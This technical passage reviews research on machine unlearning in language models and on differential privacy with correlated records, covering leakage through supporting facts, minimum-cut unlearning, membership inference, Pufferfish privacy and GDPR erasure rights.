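Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught these facts to four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and tried four unlearning methods on 55 targets, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the target, did best overall. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, its average recall was 0.75 when accuracy had to stay above 0.8, and its average accuracy was 0.77 when recall had to exceed 0.8. The model therefore lost almost a quarter of the other facts when it came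 close to forgetting one fact deeply. Forgetting the target alone lowered accuracy only slightly.

### Weak evidence and an artificial judge

Fixed rules of deduction capture only a narrow form of correlation. The rule about husbands gives the wrong answer if Wyatt is Xavier's child from an earlier marriage, and much real evidence only makes a fact more likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this uncertainty by replacing the rules with a judge.

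They took 200 facts that each of two models had learned from a large public database built on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they queried the model about related people, places and organisations, and kept the facts that it affirmed with enough confidence. These formed a network of supporting facts, with chains of up to three steps from the subject of the target fact to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well one could infer the target from the network alone. Effectiveness is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

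One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned this fact high confidence, but it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner. The judge inferred the target fact from these two facts. They do not prove it, because an architect can work for a company without designing all its buildings.

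Measured effectiveness fell by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half, compared with testing the target alone. Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem because the methods had barely worked to begin with. In one setting, a 108% fall was a change from 0.037 to −0.003. A version of *negative preference optimisation*, which lowers the probability of the target answer relative to the original model, is a more informative case. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its effectiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.585 when supporting facts were counted, while 94% of the model's answers to neighbouring questions stayed the same.

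The drop was smallest where unlearning had done the most harm. On the same Llama model, one method scored 0.956 on the target alone and 0.904 with the supporting facts, but it preserved only 17.5% of the neighbouring answers, leaving little from which to infer the target.

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues had three doctoral students rate 50 of the networks, and the students' ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. In some disagreements the judge had missed a chain of several steps, and in others the students had missed chains in networks of 50 to 100 facts. Both errors would make a leak look smaller than it is.

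### Cutting the supporting facts

If a model can infer the target from supporting facts, an obvious remedy is to make it forget some of those facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for these facts, selects a minimal set whose removal breaks every chain of inference to the target, and unlearns that set together with the target.

The search prompts the model for facts related to the target's subject, then for facts related to those. It also reads the model's internal states for names the model associates with the subject but leaves out of its answer. Another language model discards chains that do not support the target. Each remaining fact gets a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and a standard algorithm finds the *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the smallest total weight that includes at least one fact from every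 chain.

Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. One chain of facts connects them through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 in each of Ron's links to his parents, 0.85 in Ginny's link to Arthur and 0.80 in her link to Molly. The minimum cut removes Ginny's two links, which total 1.65, so making the model forget that Ron is her brother also makes it forget who her parents are.

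Wang and colleagues tested the method with five unlearning algorithms and 100 facts from the novels for each of two recent models. Their forgetting score differs from Wei and colleagues' score. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in the chain wrong. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. The table gives results for gradient ascent and for negative preference optimisation (NPO) combined with further training on facts to be kept. "Kept" is the share of answers to neighbouring questions that did not change.

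| Model | Facts to forget | Forgetting, gradient ascent | Kept, gradient ascent | Forgetting, NPO | Kept, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | target only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | target and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 70.7% | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Gemma4-31B | target only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
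| Gemma4-31B | target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

The cut does better than forgetting only the target in every case, and it avoids the collapse caused by removing all the supporting facts. On Gemma, gradient ascent on the full set also reduced the score on a general reasoning test from 0.814 to zero, while the cut reduced it to 0.698.

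The "kept" columns understate the collateral loss because the neighbouring questions exclude the supporting facts. For example, forgetting who Ginny's parents are would not count as a loss. The forgetting scores are averages over chains, but an observer needs only one intact chain to recover the deleted fact. For Qwen, the reference network contains about 32 supporting chains per target. If each chain were either broken or intact, a score of 0.926 would leave roughly two intact for the average target.

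Some chains survive because the search misses them. The search found at least one valid chain for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but on Gemma it found 1,376 chains in total, compared with 2,794 in the reference network. Forgetting also weakened as the number of targets grew, with the average score of the five algorithms on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200.

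Deep unlearning conflicts with the certificate. If Ginny's parents can be identified from the retained data, a retrained model may well reveal who they are, and the two-sided bound then requires a certified model to reveal almost as much. A model that no longer reveals who they are could be certified only for a larger deletion that includes the supporting records.

### Why gradient ascent damages related knowledge

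On Qwen, gradient ascent on the targets alone already scored 0.799 on the supporting chains, which were not meant to be forgotten. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) attributes this kind of spillover to statistical dependence between the deleted and retained data.

Their simplest argument concerns deleted records chosen at random. A retrained model has not seen these records, so they are like new test data to it, and it should do about as well on them as on any other test data. For a deletion set F, the probability that the two accuracies differ by at least t is at most

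2·exp(−2|F|t²).

With 1,000 deleted records, there is at most a 1.3% chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new cases by five percentage points or more. If it gets 90% of new cases right, it will almost certainly get between 85% and 95% of the deleted ones right. Gradient ascent lowers a model's accuracy on the deleted records, which moves it away from the retrained model.

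Adding ordinary training on the retained records does not always help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a classifier with an exponential loss, and an extreme case of their formulas shows the difficulty. Suppose that all the records are alike and the model has a single weight w. The average loss is e^(−w), and training also adds a penalty of 0.05·w² to keep the weight small. The best weight is then about 1.75. Deleting some of the records leaves the average loss unchanged, so retraining gives 1.75 again, and the right update is to do nothing. A method that combines descent on the retained records with ascent on the deleted ones minimises

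e^(−w) − e^(−w) + 0.05·w².

The first two terms cancel, leaving only the penalty, and the weight goes to zero. The model loses everything it learned from the retained records, because they carried the same information as the deleted ones. For less extreme data, the original weight provably lies between the retrained weight and the weight this method approaches, over a range of deletion-set sizes. Within that range, every step towards the method's solution moves the model further from the retrained one.

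Later fine-tuning cannot always repair the damage either. They construct a small problem with 14 examples in which two of four identical examples are to be deleted. Ascent on the two deleted examples cancels descent on the two that remain, so none of the four affects the result. The method reaches a boundary that classifies 10 of the 12 retained examples correctly, while retraining gets 11. This boundary is a local minimum, so fine-tuning on the retained data in small steps cannot leave it.

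In tests on CIFAR-10, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models. Most settings of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because gradient ascent is also very sensitive to the step size and stopping point. They exempt certified methods from the criticism because these methods don't try to make the model worse on the deleted records.

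*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* measures the damage on the retained records most similar to the deleted ones. In one experiment, a model that sorts pictures into 20 broad categories has to forget aquarium fish while keeping the four other kinds of fish. One existing method reduced test accuracy on aquarium fish from 90% to 0.7%, but accuracy on the other fish also fell, from 80% to 2.8%. An average over all the retained data would have largely hidden this loss, because accuracy on everything else fell only from 85.3% to 82.1%.

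The two-phase method in that work lowers test accuracy on aquarium fish to 2.3% and keeps it at 78.2% on the other fish. Its repair phase needs an extra constraint on the errors for the deleted class. Without it, relearning the other fish partly restored the deleted class, and test accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 14.3%.

Forgetting spreads too far here, which is the opposite of the privacy concern. Retraining is also unlikely to produce near-zero accuracy on aquarium fish. A model trained on the other four kinds would probably recognise many aquarium fish as fish, so an observer can tell what was deleted from a model that almost always fails on them.

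### Tests of leakage and bounds on it

None of these experiments establishes an upper limit on leakage. A successful extraction proves that a model leaks, but a failed one shows only that the questions tried did not work. Even if an attack failed on 100 targets drawn at random, it could still succeed on up to about 3% of all targets, at 95% confidence, and a better attack might succeed on more. The searches for supporting facts are also limited to chains of named relations, so they can miss statistical associations, such as the one between a person's writing style and their native language.

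The scores also don't measure leakage. Estimating leakage would require sampling many datasets in which the secret is true and many in which it is false from a stated prior, with the retained records varying according to the correlations. One would then have to train a model on each dataset and apply unlearning to it. The estimate would still hold only for that prior.

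## Is it a privacy failure when other people's records reveal a fact?

Researchers on differential privacy (DP) have disagreed about this question since 2011, although both sides accept the same mathematics. Critics hold that privacy fails whenever a release lets an observer infer someone's secret, no matter whose records reveal it. Defenders reply that a release can wrong people only through their own records. Certified unlearning relies on the same defense, but the defense is weaker there because an unlearning certificate, unlike DP, does not limit what each relative's record can reveal.

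### No free lunch

Kifer and Machanavajjhala opened the dispute with *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), which proves that no useful release can protect a secret against every prior. Their standard of usefulness is low. The procedure M only has to tell a few datasets apart, so there must be k datasets x₁, …, x_k and k non-overlapping sets of releases T₁, …, T_k such that

Pr[M(x_i) ∈ T_i] > 1 − η for every i,

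where η is a small probability of error. A DP count easily qualifies. With 1,000 people and Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives ε = 0.1, the published count is near 0 if nobody has some habit and near 1,000 if everybody has it. An observer who draws the line at 500 almost never confuses the two.

The proof for a yes-or-no secret uses a prior that assigns probability 1/2 to x₁, where the secret is true, and 1/2 to x₂, where it is false. The observer's probability of guessing the secret correctly is 1/2 before the release and above 1 − η afterwards. In the count example, an observer who knows that either all 1,000 people have the habit or none do will learn from the release whether any particular person has it.

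DP does not protect against such a prior. If the secret concerns one record and is true in both datasets, editing that record in x₂ can make the secret false there. DP limits the effect of this edit on the release, so the chance of misreading x₂ grows by a factor of at most e^ε. When a record has less effect on the release, a prior can tie it more freely to something the release does reveal.

A guarantee that holds under every prior would have to apply the DP inequality to any two datasets, not only to those that differ in one record. Kifer and Machanavajjhala call this *free-lunch privacy*. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) links it to a limit on how much a release leaks about each record, whatever the distribution of the data. For the count, free-lunch privacy would require noise of scale 10,000, ten times the number of people.

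One can object that the prior in the proof describes no real population. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* partly supports this objection. It finds that leakage exceeds the DP parameter ε only when records are correlated, and its proofs approach the worst case using distributions with less and less uncertainty. When the data are very uncertain, leakage can be noticeably smaller than ε. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's argument therefore depends on examples with believable priors.

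Suppose that a contagious disease has infected either all ten members of a household or none, and that someone publishes the number of cases at their address with DP noise at ε = 0.5. The true count is 0 or 10, so the release can shift the odds of infection by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. An observer who began at even odds could then be 99.3% sure whether any one member is infected. If the members' infections were unrelated, the limit would be a factor of 1.65, and the observer could be at most 62% sure.

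Another example is a social network that starts as two separate communities with at most one friendship between them. Friends introduce friends, so an early link can lead to many others. Noise that hides a single link does not hide all the links that grew from it. If the first friendship led to 30 more, a noisy count of the links between the communities at ε = 0.1 could shift the odds that it existed by a factor of about 22. How much an observer could infer varied between the network growth models that Kifer and Machanavajjhala tried.

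Their example of published statistics involves no relationship between people. Imagine a table that counts the people in each of 10,000 categories, and suppose that an agency has already published the exact sum of every two neighbouring counts. Now it releases each count with Laplace noise of scale 10. This gives ε = 0.2, since changing one person's record can alter two counts by one each. A single noisy count is typically off by about 14. But the exact sums link all the counts, so each noisy count yields a separate estimate of the first one:

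x₁ = a₁ − x₂ = a₁ − a₂ + x₃ = …,

where a_i is the published sum of x_i and x_{i+1}. Averaging the 10,000 estimates reduces the typical error to 0.14, and rounding then gives the exact count more than 99.9% of the time. The other counts follow by subtraction. DP promises that two tables differing in one record will look alike, but at most one of those tables agrees with the published sums. A defender can fairly blame the earlier release, which had no noise. That is little help to an agency which has already made such a release and cannot withdraw it.

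Weaker correlations can matter too. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016), Ghosh and Kleinberg compare a DP release about correlated people to a magnetic field acting on a material whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. Such materials can change state abruptly, and small changes in correlation or in ε can similarly have very large effects on what an observer can infer. One of the most standard DP mechanisms is among the worst at limiting these inferences.

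### An older impossibility result

Dwork and Naor had already proved a similar result in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), but drew the opposite lesson. They started from the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 goal that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Suppose an observer knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average woman in her country. Publishing the average then reveals her height to the observer, whether or not she is in the database.

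The general proof uses encryption. A useful release contains something the observer could not have predicted, and this unpredictable part can serve as a key. Suppose the observer's background knowledge is the secret encrypted with that key. The observer cannot learn the secret from this background knowledge alone, but can decrypt it using the release. The argument works for almost any useful release and any secret.

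DP therefore covers observers with any prior beliefs, but it measures how much difference one record makes instead of comparing an observer's beliefs before and after the release. Kifer and Machanavajjhala would still measure what an observer learns, and would state which priors the guarantee covers. Later frameworks, including Pufferfish, use this second approach.

### Changing a record and learning what it contains

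Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain the disagreement with a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who are considering a DP survey about a genetic disease. Let D_i be Ada's entry in the data, r a possible set of entries from everyone else, and O the output. There are two ways to ask how O depends on D_i:

Pr[O = o | do(D_i = d)] = Σ_r Pr[r] · Pr[M(r, d) = o]

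Pr[O = o | D_i = d] = Σ_r Pr[r | D_i = d] · Pr[M(r, d) = o]

In the first line, someone sets Ada's entry to d. This intervention, written "do", does not affect the other entries, so their probabilities stay the same for every d. DP bounds the change in each term, and therefore in the sum, by a factor of e^ε. In the second line, an observer learns that Ada's entry is d. That is also evidence about Byron's entry, so the probabilities of r change too, and DP does not bound that change.

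Suppose the survey publishes a count with noise of scale 1/ε, and Ada and her son Byron always share the same status. Changing only Ada's entry moves the count by one, so the likelihood of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Learning that her entry is positive rather than negative raises the expected count by two, because Byron's must be positive too, and the factor can reach e^(2ε).

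Tschantz and colleagues prove that DP is equivalent to requiring the first kind of bound for every distribution of the data, without assuming that entries are independent. The second kind of bound is stronger, and DP implies it only if the entries are independent or the observer already knows every entry but one. The literature misleadingly calls an observer who knows that much a "strong adversary". An observer who knows Byron's entry has already learned what it implies about Ada, so one who doesn't know it can learn more from the release.

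Kasiviswanathan and Smith's comparison of two posteriors leads to the same conclusion, because Byron's entry informs both posteriors and so does not explain any difference between them. The causal version is tighter because it is equivalent to DP with the same ε, whereas the bound on beliefs needs a larger ε.

An unlearning certificate is a causal guarantee, because deletion is an intervention on the input that leaves the retained records unchanged.

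### Does differential privacy assume independence?

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, wrote that DP mechanisms need independent records to provide their guarantees. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, objected in the comments on their blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He argued that DP's own guarantee still holds when records are correlated, and that a different, stronger guarantee fails. He distinguished data that come *from* a person, which DP conceals, from data *about* a person, which it may not conceal.

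The causal equivalence proves that McSherry is right about the wording, but the claim persists. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) states that both DP and its local version, in which people add noise to their own data before sharing it, were first defined on the assumption that the data's attributes are unrelated.

Mittal and colleagues made a better point when they replied that system designers apply DP to social, communication and genetic data without checking whether withholding one's own record protects the secret. In such data it often does not, so people may believe they have a protection they do not have.

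Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal support their case with a large attack and a two-record example. In the example, D_i is uniform between 0 and 1, and D_j = 0.5·D_i + 0.5·X, where X is independent and also uniform. An analyst publishes the sum with noise of scale 1/ε. Raising D_i from 0 to 1 raises D_j by 0.5 on average, so the sum rises by 1.5 and the odds can shift by a factor of e^(1.5ε) instead of e^ε. The example is sound, but the same correlation helps privacy if the analyst publishes the difference D_i − D_j, which rises by only 0.5 and lowers the factor to e^(0.5ε).

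The attack used data from Gowalla, a social network whose users shared their locations by "checking in". Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal selected 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 98,802 check-ins and 47,502 friendships. They represented each user by the coordinates of their six most-visited places, sorted the users into eight clusters, and published the cluster centres with DP noise. The attacker knew the locations of everyone except the target. In one version, the attacker also knew the friendship network and gave more weight to locations close to the target's friends, because friends tend to visit places near one another.

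Knowing the friendships made the attacker's guesses more accurate. The researchers measured leakage as the fall in the attacker's uncertainty, which started at 8.38 bits. When the attacker used the friendships, leakage exceeded the limit the researchers had derived from ε. An attacker who knew the friendships but only 3,500 users' locations learned more than one who knew all 6,968 users' locations and ignored the friendships.

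These figures do not establish that the release caused the extra leakage. The attacker's belief in a candidate location is proportional to the product of two factors:

Pr[release | location, other users' data] · Pr[location | other users' data].

Under DP, the first factor can vary between locations by a ratio of at most e^ε. The friendships enter through the second factor, which would be the same if nobody had published anything. The starting figure of 8.38 bits ignores the friendships, so the measured fall includes whatever they reveal by themselves. McSherry asked about the leakage at ε = 0, where the release is pure noise and can't reveal anything. Liu answered that the leakage stays above zero for an attacker who knows the dependencies, because the dependencies themselves leak information.

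The release could give the attacker with 3,500 locations more information, because it also reflects the 3,468 users whose locations this attacker did not know. Measuring how much the release adds would require comparing this attacker with one who has the same locations and friendships but not the release.

### Membership when the records share a source

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, turned to trained models. They measure a membership attack by its *advantage*, the share of true members it identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. An attack that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. When members and non-members come independently from the same population, they prove that (ε, δ)-DP training limits the advantage to

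(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

That is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

In a modified version of the game, the trainer picks one group at random, such as the patients of one hospital, and trains only on that group. The non-members come from other groups, and the attacker doesn't know which group the trainer picked. Each training record is therefore evidence about the others, and the bound no longer applies. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, DP only limits the shift in the odds to a factor of e^(nε). With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, that factor is e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit.

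In experiments with six real datasets, Humphries and colleagues used existing attacks that had no information about the dependencies. On census data they had split into two artificial clusters, the attacks were nearly perfect against models trained with DP at ε = 1 or more. When the training data contained only women, a model with ε = 0.01 was about as vulnerable as a model trained without DP on equal numbers of men and women. When the training data contained mostly men, the attack's advantage could become negative, because the model predicted women's incomes more accurately and the attack classified accurately predicted records as members.

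Natural divisions in the data also helped the attacks. For heart patients from four hospitals, the attacks did significantly better when the trainer used one hospital's data than when the researchers shuffled all four hospitals' data together. The increase was smaller for hospital records from one Texas region, but considerable for two extracts from the 1994 US census prepared by different researchers.

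Humphries and colleagues stress that their results do not mean DP is broken. The design of the experiments also limits what the results mean for any one person, because no non-member came from the same group as the members. An attack could therefore succeed by recognising the group. A patient from the members' hospital whose record the trainer left out would probably look like a member too. Such an attack reveals where the person was a patient, which may be sensitive, but not whether the trainer used their record. Deleting that record and retraining would hardly change the result, since the other patients' records would remain in the training data.

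### Is science a privacy attack?

Defenders of differential privacy (DP) often cite Dwork and Roth's example of a smoker whose insurer reads that smoking causes cancer. If every inference from a release counts as a privacy violation, then so does the insurer's inference that the smoker is at higher risk of cancer. For that reason, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, rejects comparisons of belief before and after a release.

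This dispute became public over the census. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Their predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's DP data as with the 2010 census, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that DP was working as intended. The predictor had learned a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and its prediction for a person would change if that person moved across the country. Bun and colleagues compared this to predicting a smoker's cancer risk from research done before he was born.

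The reply is convincing for averages over large populations, but the line between science and disclosure is less clear than the example suggests. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang study "non-independent reasoning", learning about one record from others that follow the same distribution. They point out that DP treats this reasoning as harmless by definition, though it can be accurate enough to disclose private information about an individual.

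### A regularity, a genome and a duplicate

The defenders' reply contains two distinct claims. The first is that the person's own record did not cause the inference. The second is that the inference revealed a general truth, not a detail of someone's life. DP can support both claims because it limits the effect of every record. With a small ε, facts that depend on a handful of records stay mostly hidden, and those that remain visible are mainly supported by many records. Certified unlearning can support only the first claim.

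The two parts agree when the fact is a regularity in the population. Suppose a study follows 1,000 smokers and 150 of them develop cancer. Removing one smoker who developed it changes the rate from 15.0% to 14.9%, so the insurer's conclusion about that smoker stays the same. A deletion request gives no reason to suppress the finding, and suppressing it would require discarding most of the study.

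When a fact is inferred from a relative's genome, the causal part still holds, because the inference comes from someone else's record. But the fact concerns one family, and a test that Bun and colleagues propose counts against calling it mere statistics. They argue that the ethnicity prediction is not about the individual because it does not follow her when she moves, whereas a prediction from her brother's genome still applies to her wherever she lives.

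The two guarantees also give very different levels of protection. In the earlier example, if the operator trains on the three relatives' records with DP at ε = 0.5, the model can shift the odds about the deleted person by a factor of at most e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the belief rises from 50% to no more than 82%. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 57%. Under a certificate with ε = 0.5, the belief is at least 99.6% if the retrained model reveals the relatives' traits. DP limits the harm here but does not eliminate it. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples* reports that an adversary can infer sensitive genomic data from DP results by using family members' genomes.

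McSherry accepts that removing one's own genome may not protect it when a close relative's stays. He asks whether anyone has a right to suppress a relative's contribution, and writes, "In a very real sense, your genomic information is not *your* secret." A brother may want his record to stay in the study, and a rule that completely protected his sister from inferences would override his choice. This conflict does not settle how much the model should reveal, because an operator could keep the brother's record and still train with differential privacy.

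If a database holds the same patient's file twice and the operator deletes one copy, the causal reply is formally correct, because the deleted row no longer affects the model. But it doesn't resolve the privacy problem, because the other copy is the patient's data too. The failure comes from the choice of the deletion set U, not from the inequality. The operator can put both copies in U, just as DP practitioners can treat everything from one person as a single record.

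A letter in someone else's mailbox is a harder case. It came from the sender and may be entirely about them, but the recipient holds it and may have good reasons to keep it. Distinguishing data from a person from data about a person doesn't clearly settle the case, because the letter can be both.

### What a deletion request changes

Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that people who have not yet decided whether to contribute their data will be hardly worse off if they do. Someone who requests deletion, however, has already contributed and wants something undone. Under European law, what that person can demand depends on what the data are about.

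Article 17(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Neither phrase requires the data to have come from the person, so the right covers a second copy of a patient's file. Under Article 17(2), an organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person has asked them to erase "any links to, or copy or replication of, those personal data".

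One piece of information can concern several people. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. The letter in the recipient's mailbox can likewise be two people's personal data. Article 17(3) limits erasure where processing is necessary for purposes such as freedom of expression and legal claims. It also exempts scientific research where erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair" the research's objectives.

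Official guidance leaves the question open for genomes. In its *Working Document on Genetic Data* (2004), the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities before the GDPR, said that relatives might count as data subjects with all the rights that follow, or might have only a separate right to information that affects their own interests. In 2003, Iceland's Supreme Court allowed a woman to keep her dead father's medical records out of a national health database. It reasoned that she had her own privacy interest in the records because they could reveal hereditary characteristics that also applied to her. This reasoning matches the critics' position, although a living brother, unlike her dead father, could object.

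These GDPR provisions require an organisation to erase data, not to prevent every inference about the person. If a brother's genome legally "concerns" his sister, her erasure request covers his record, which an ordinary deletion set would leave out. Otherwise, the organisation can comply with Article 17 and still keep a model trained on his genome that reveals her trait.

Deletion requests also raise a difficulty within the causal reading. The model of Tschantz and colleagues requires that one person's entry has no effect on anyone else's. Suppose a woman joined a genealogy service and entered her three siblings' details. Deleting only her own record leaves the siblings' records in the data, including the data used to retrain the reference model, even though they would not exist if she had never joined. The same is true of friendships in a social network that grew from a person's link between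 two communities, if that link was the first. If the woman is owed the model that would have existed without her participation, the deletion set must include the records that exist only because she took part.

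## Which privacy definitions take correlation into account?

Several privacy definitions limit what an observer can infer from correlated records. Pufferfish, Bayesian differential privacy, dependent differential privacy and inferential privacy compare what an observer would see under different values of the secret, so they count whatever correlated records reveal about it. Coupled-worlds privacy counts only what a release reveals beyond a version of the data with chosen records removed. How much an observer can infer depends on which correlations the observer knows about, so most of these guarantees depend on specifying those correlations correctly.

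### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that no useful release can protect a secret against every prior, so in *Pufferfish* (2014) they proposed a template in which the operator states which priors matter. The operator supplies a list of secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a class Θ of priors. Each distribution θ in Θ represents what some observer might believe about the whole dataset before the release.

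The protection covers only the distinctions between paired statements. Pairing "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" hides which disease Bob has, but the release may still reveal that he is ill unless the operator also pairs "Bob is ill" with "Bob is healthy". Similarly, pairing neighbouring salary bands hides which of the two bands a salary falls in, but the release can still reveal roughly what someone earns.

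Let X be the dataset, which the observer treats as a random draw from θ. A procedure M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every listed pair (s, s′), every θ in Θ that considers both possible, and every set W of releases,

Pr[M(X) ∈ W | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ W | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. In DP the two datasets are fixed and only M is random. Here the probabilities also cover the observer's uncertainty about everyone's records, including what s implies about them.

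The bound on beliefs follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the observer's odds after the release as

Pr[s | M(X) ∈ W, θ] / Pr[s′ | M(X) ∈ W, θ] = (Pr[M(X) ∈ W | s, θ] / Pr[M(X) ∈ W | s′, θ]) · (Pr[s | θ] / Pr[s′ | θ]).

The last factor is the odds before the release, and the Pufferfish inequality keeps the factor in front of it between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the leakage is at most ε for every prior in Θ. This bound depends only on the observer's beliefs about the rest of the data given each secret, not on how likely the observer thought s was beforehand.

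Kifer and Machanavajjhala also write that when data are correlated, "deletion of a tuple does not limit inference about it", because other records contain information about it. They suggest that people may want to cooperate to limit such inferences.

### Independent records and unrestricted priors

Differential privacy is the Pufferfish definition for observers who believe that all records are independent. Let Θ contain every prior with independent records, allowing any probability that each person is in the data and any distribution for that person's record. Let each pair consist of the statements "this person's record is present with value t" and "this person has no record". Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that Pufferfish is then exactly ε-DP, in the version that compares datasets with and without one record.

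DP implies the Pufferfish guarantee because independence rules out the problem that arose with Ada and Byron, so DP's limit on the effect of changing a record also limits the effect of learning what it contains. Conversely, the Pufferfish guarantee implies DP because Θ includes observers who are certain of every record except one. For each of these observers, the Pufferfish inequality is the DP inequality for a single pair of datasets, and together these observers cover all the pairs.

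Adding even one prior with correlated records breaks the equivalence, because some ε-DP procedure then shifts the odds of an observer with that prior by a factor of more than e^ε. The theorem does not specify the size of the excess, which depends on the strength of the correlation.

At the other extreme, Θ can contain every distribution. For any two datasets, some observer then thinks those two are equally likely and rules out all others, so M must make every two datasets look alike. This is the free-lunch privacy described earlier. A result in *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Correlated Data* (Lange, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues, 2025) implies that, for a count over 1,000 people at ε = 0.5, the published figure must be wrong by 500 or more at least about 38% of the time on some dataset. By comparison, always answering "500" requires no data and is never wrong by more than 500.

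### Bayesian and dependent differential privacy

Yang, Sato and Nakagawa (2017), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy on Correlated Data*, build on Pufferfish but vary what the observer already knows. The secrets are the values of individual records, and one distribution θ describes the correlations. In the notation used here, the definition that Lange and colleagues give requires, for every record i, every two values a and b, and every set K of other records with any values x_K,

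Pr[M(X) ∈ W | x_K, x_i = a, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ W | x_K, x_i = b, θ].

The observer knows the records in K and uses θ to reason about the rest. If K contains every record except i's, the requirement is the ordinary DP inequality. If K is empty, the observer knows only how the records are correlated. For independent records, the requirements for all K together are equivalent to DP.

The example of the three relatives shows why the definition has to cover every K. Suppose the operator deletes a person's record and publishes exactly how many of the relatives have the trait. That count can shift the odds about the deleted person by a factor of up to 729 for an observer who knew none of the relatives' traits, 81 for one who knew one, 9 for one who knew two, and 1 for one who knew all three. But when the secret is a relative's own trait, an observer who knows the other two relatives' traits can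 work out the third exactly. Protecting only against the best-informed observer, or only against the least informed, would miss one of these leaks.

In dependent differential privacy, Liu and colleagues instead widen the notion of neighbouring datasets. They assume that each record depends on at most L − 1 others, through some known probabilistic relationship. Two datasets are *dependent neighbours* if changing one record in the first, together with the changes this causes in at most L − 1 others, gives the second. M must then satisfy

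Pr[M(x) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ W]

for all dependent neighbours x and x′. If the records are independent, the definition reduces to DP.

This definition is ambiguous about weak dependence. As written, it compares two fixed datasets, so a weak correlation that could change all L records would count as much as a perfect one. But in their calculations, Liu and colleagues average over the other records' likely values, which is how their two-record example gave a factor of e^(1.5ε) instead of e^(2ε). The averaging describes an observer who does not know the other records, whereas their stated adversary knows all of them and could work out what the relatives' traits imply before seeing any release.

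The name "dependent differential privacy" is also ambiguous. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*, a survey by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), describes another definition with that name, by Zhao, which covers every set of known records. Zhao's inequality has the same form as that of Bayesian DP.

### How far ordinary differential privacy limits inference

In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg calculate how much protection an ordinary DP release gives when records are correlated. A release has ν-*inferential privacy* for person i under a prior θ if, for any two values a and b of that person's record, seeing the release multiplies the odds of a against b by at most e^ν. This is the Pufferfish inequality for a single prior, with ν in place of ε. Ghosh and Kleinberg work out ν from an existing DP guarantee, so they don't need a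 new kind of release.

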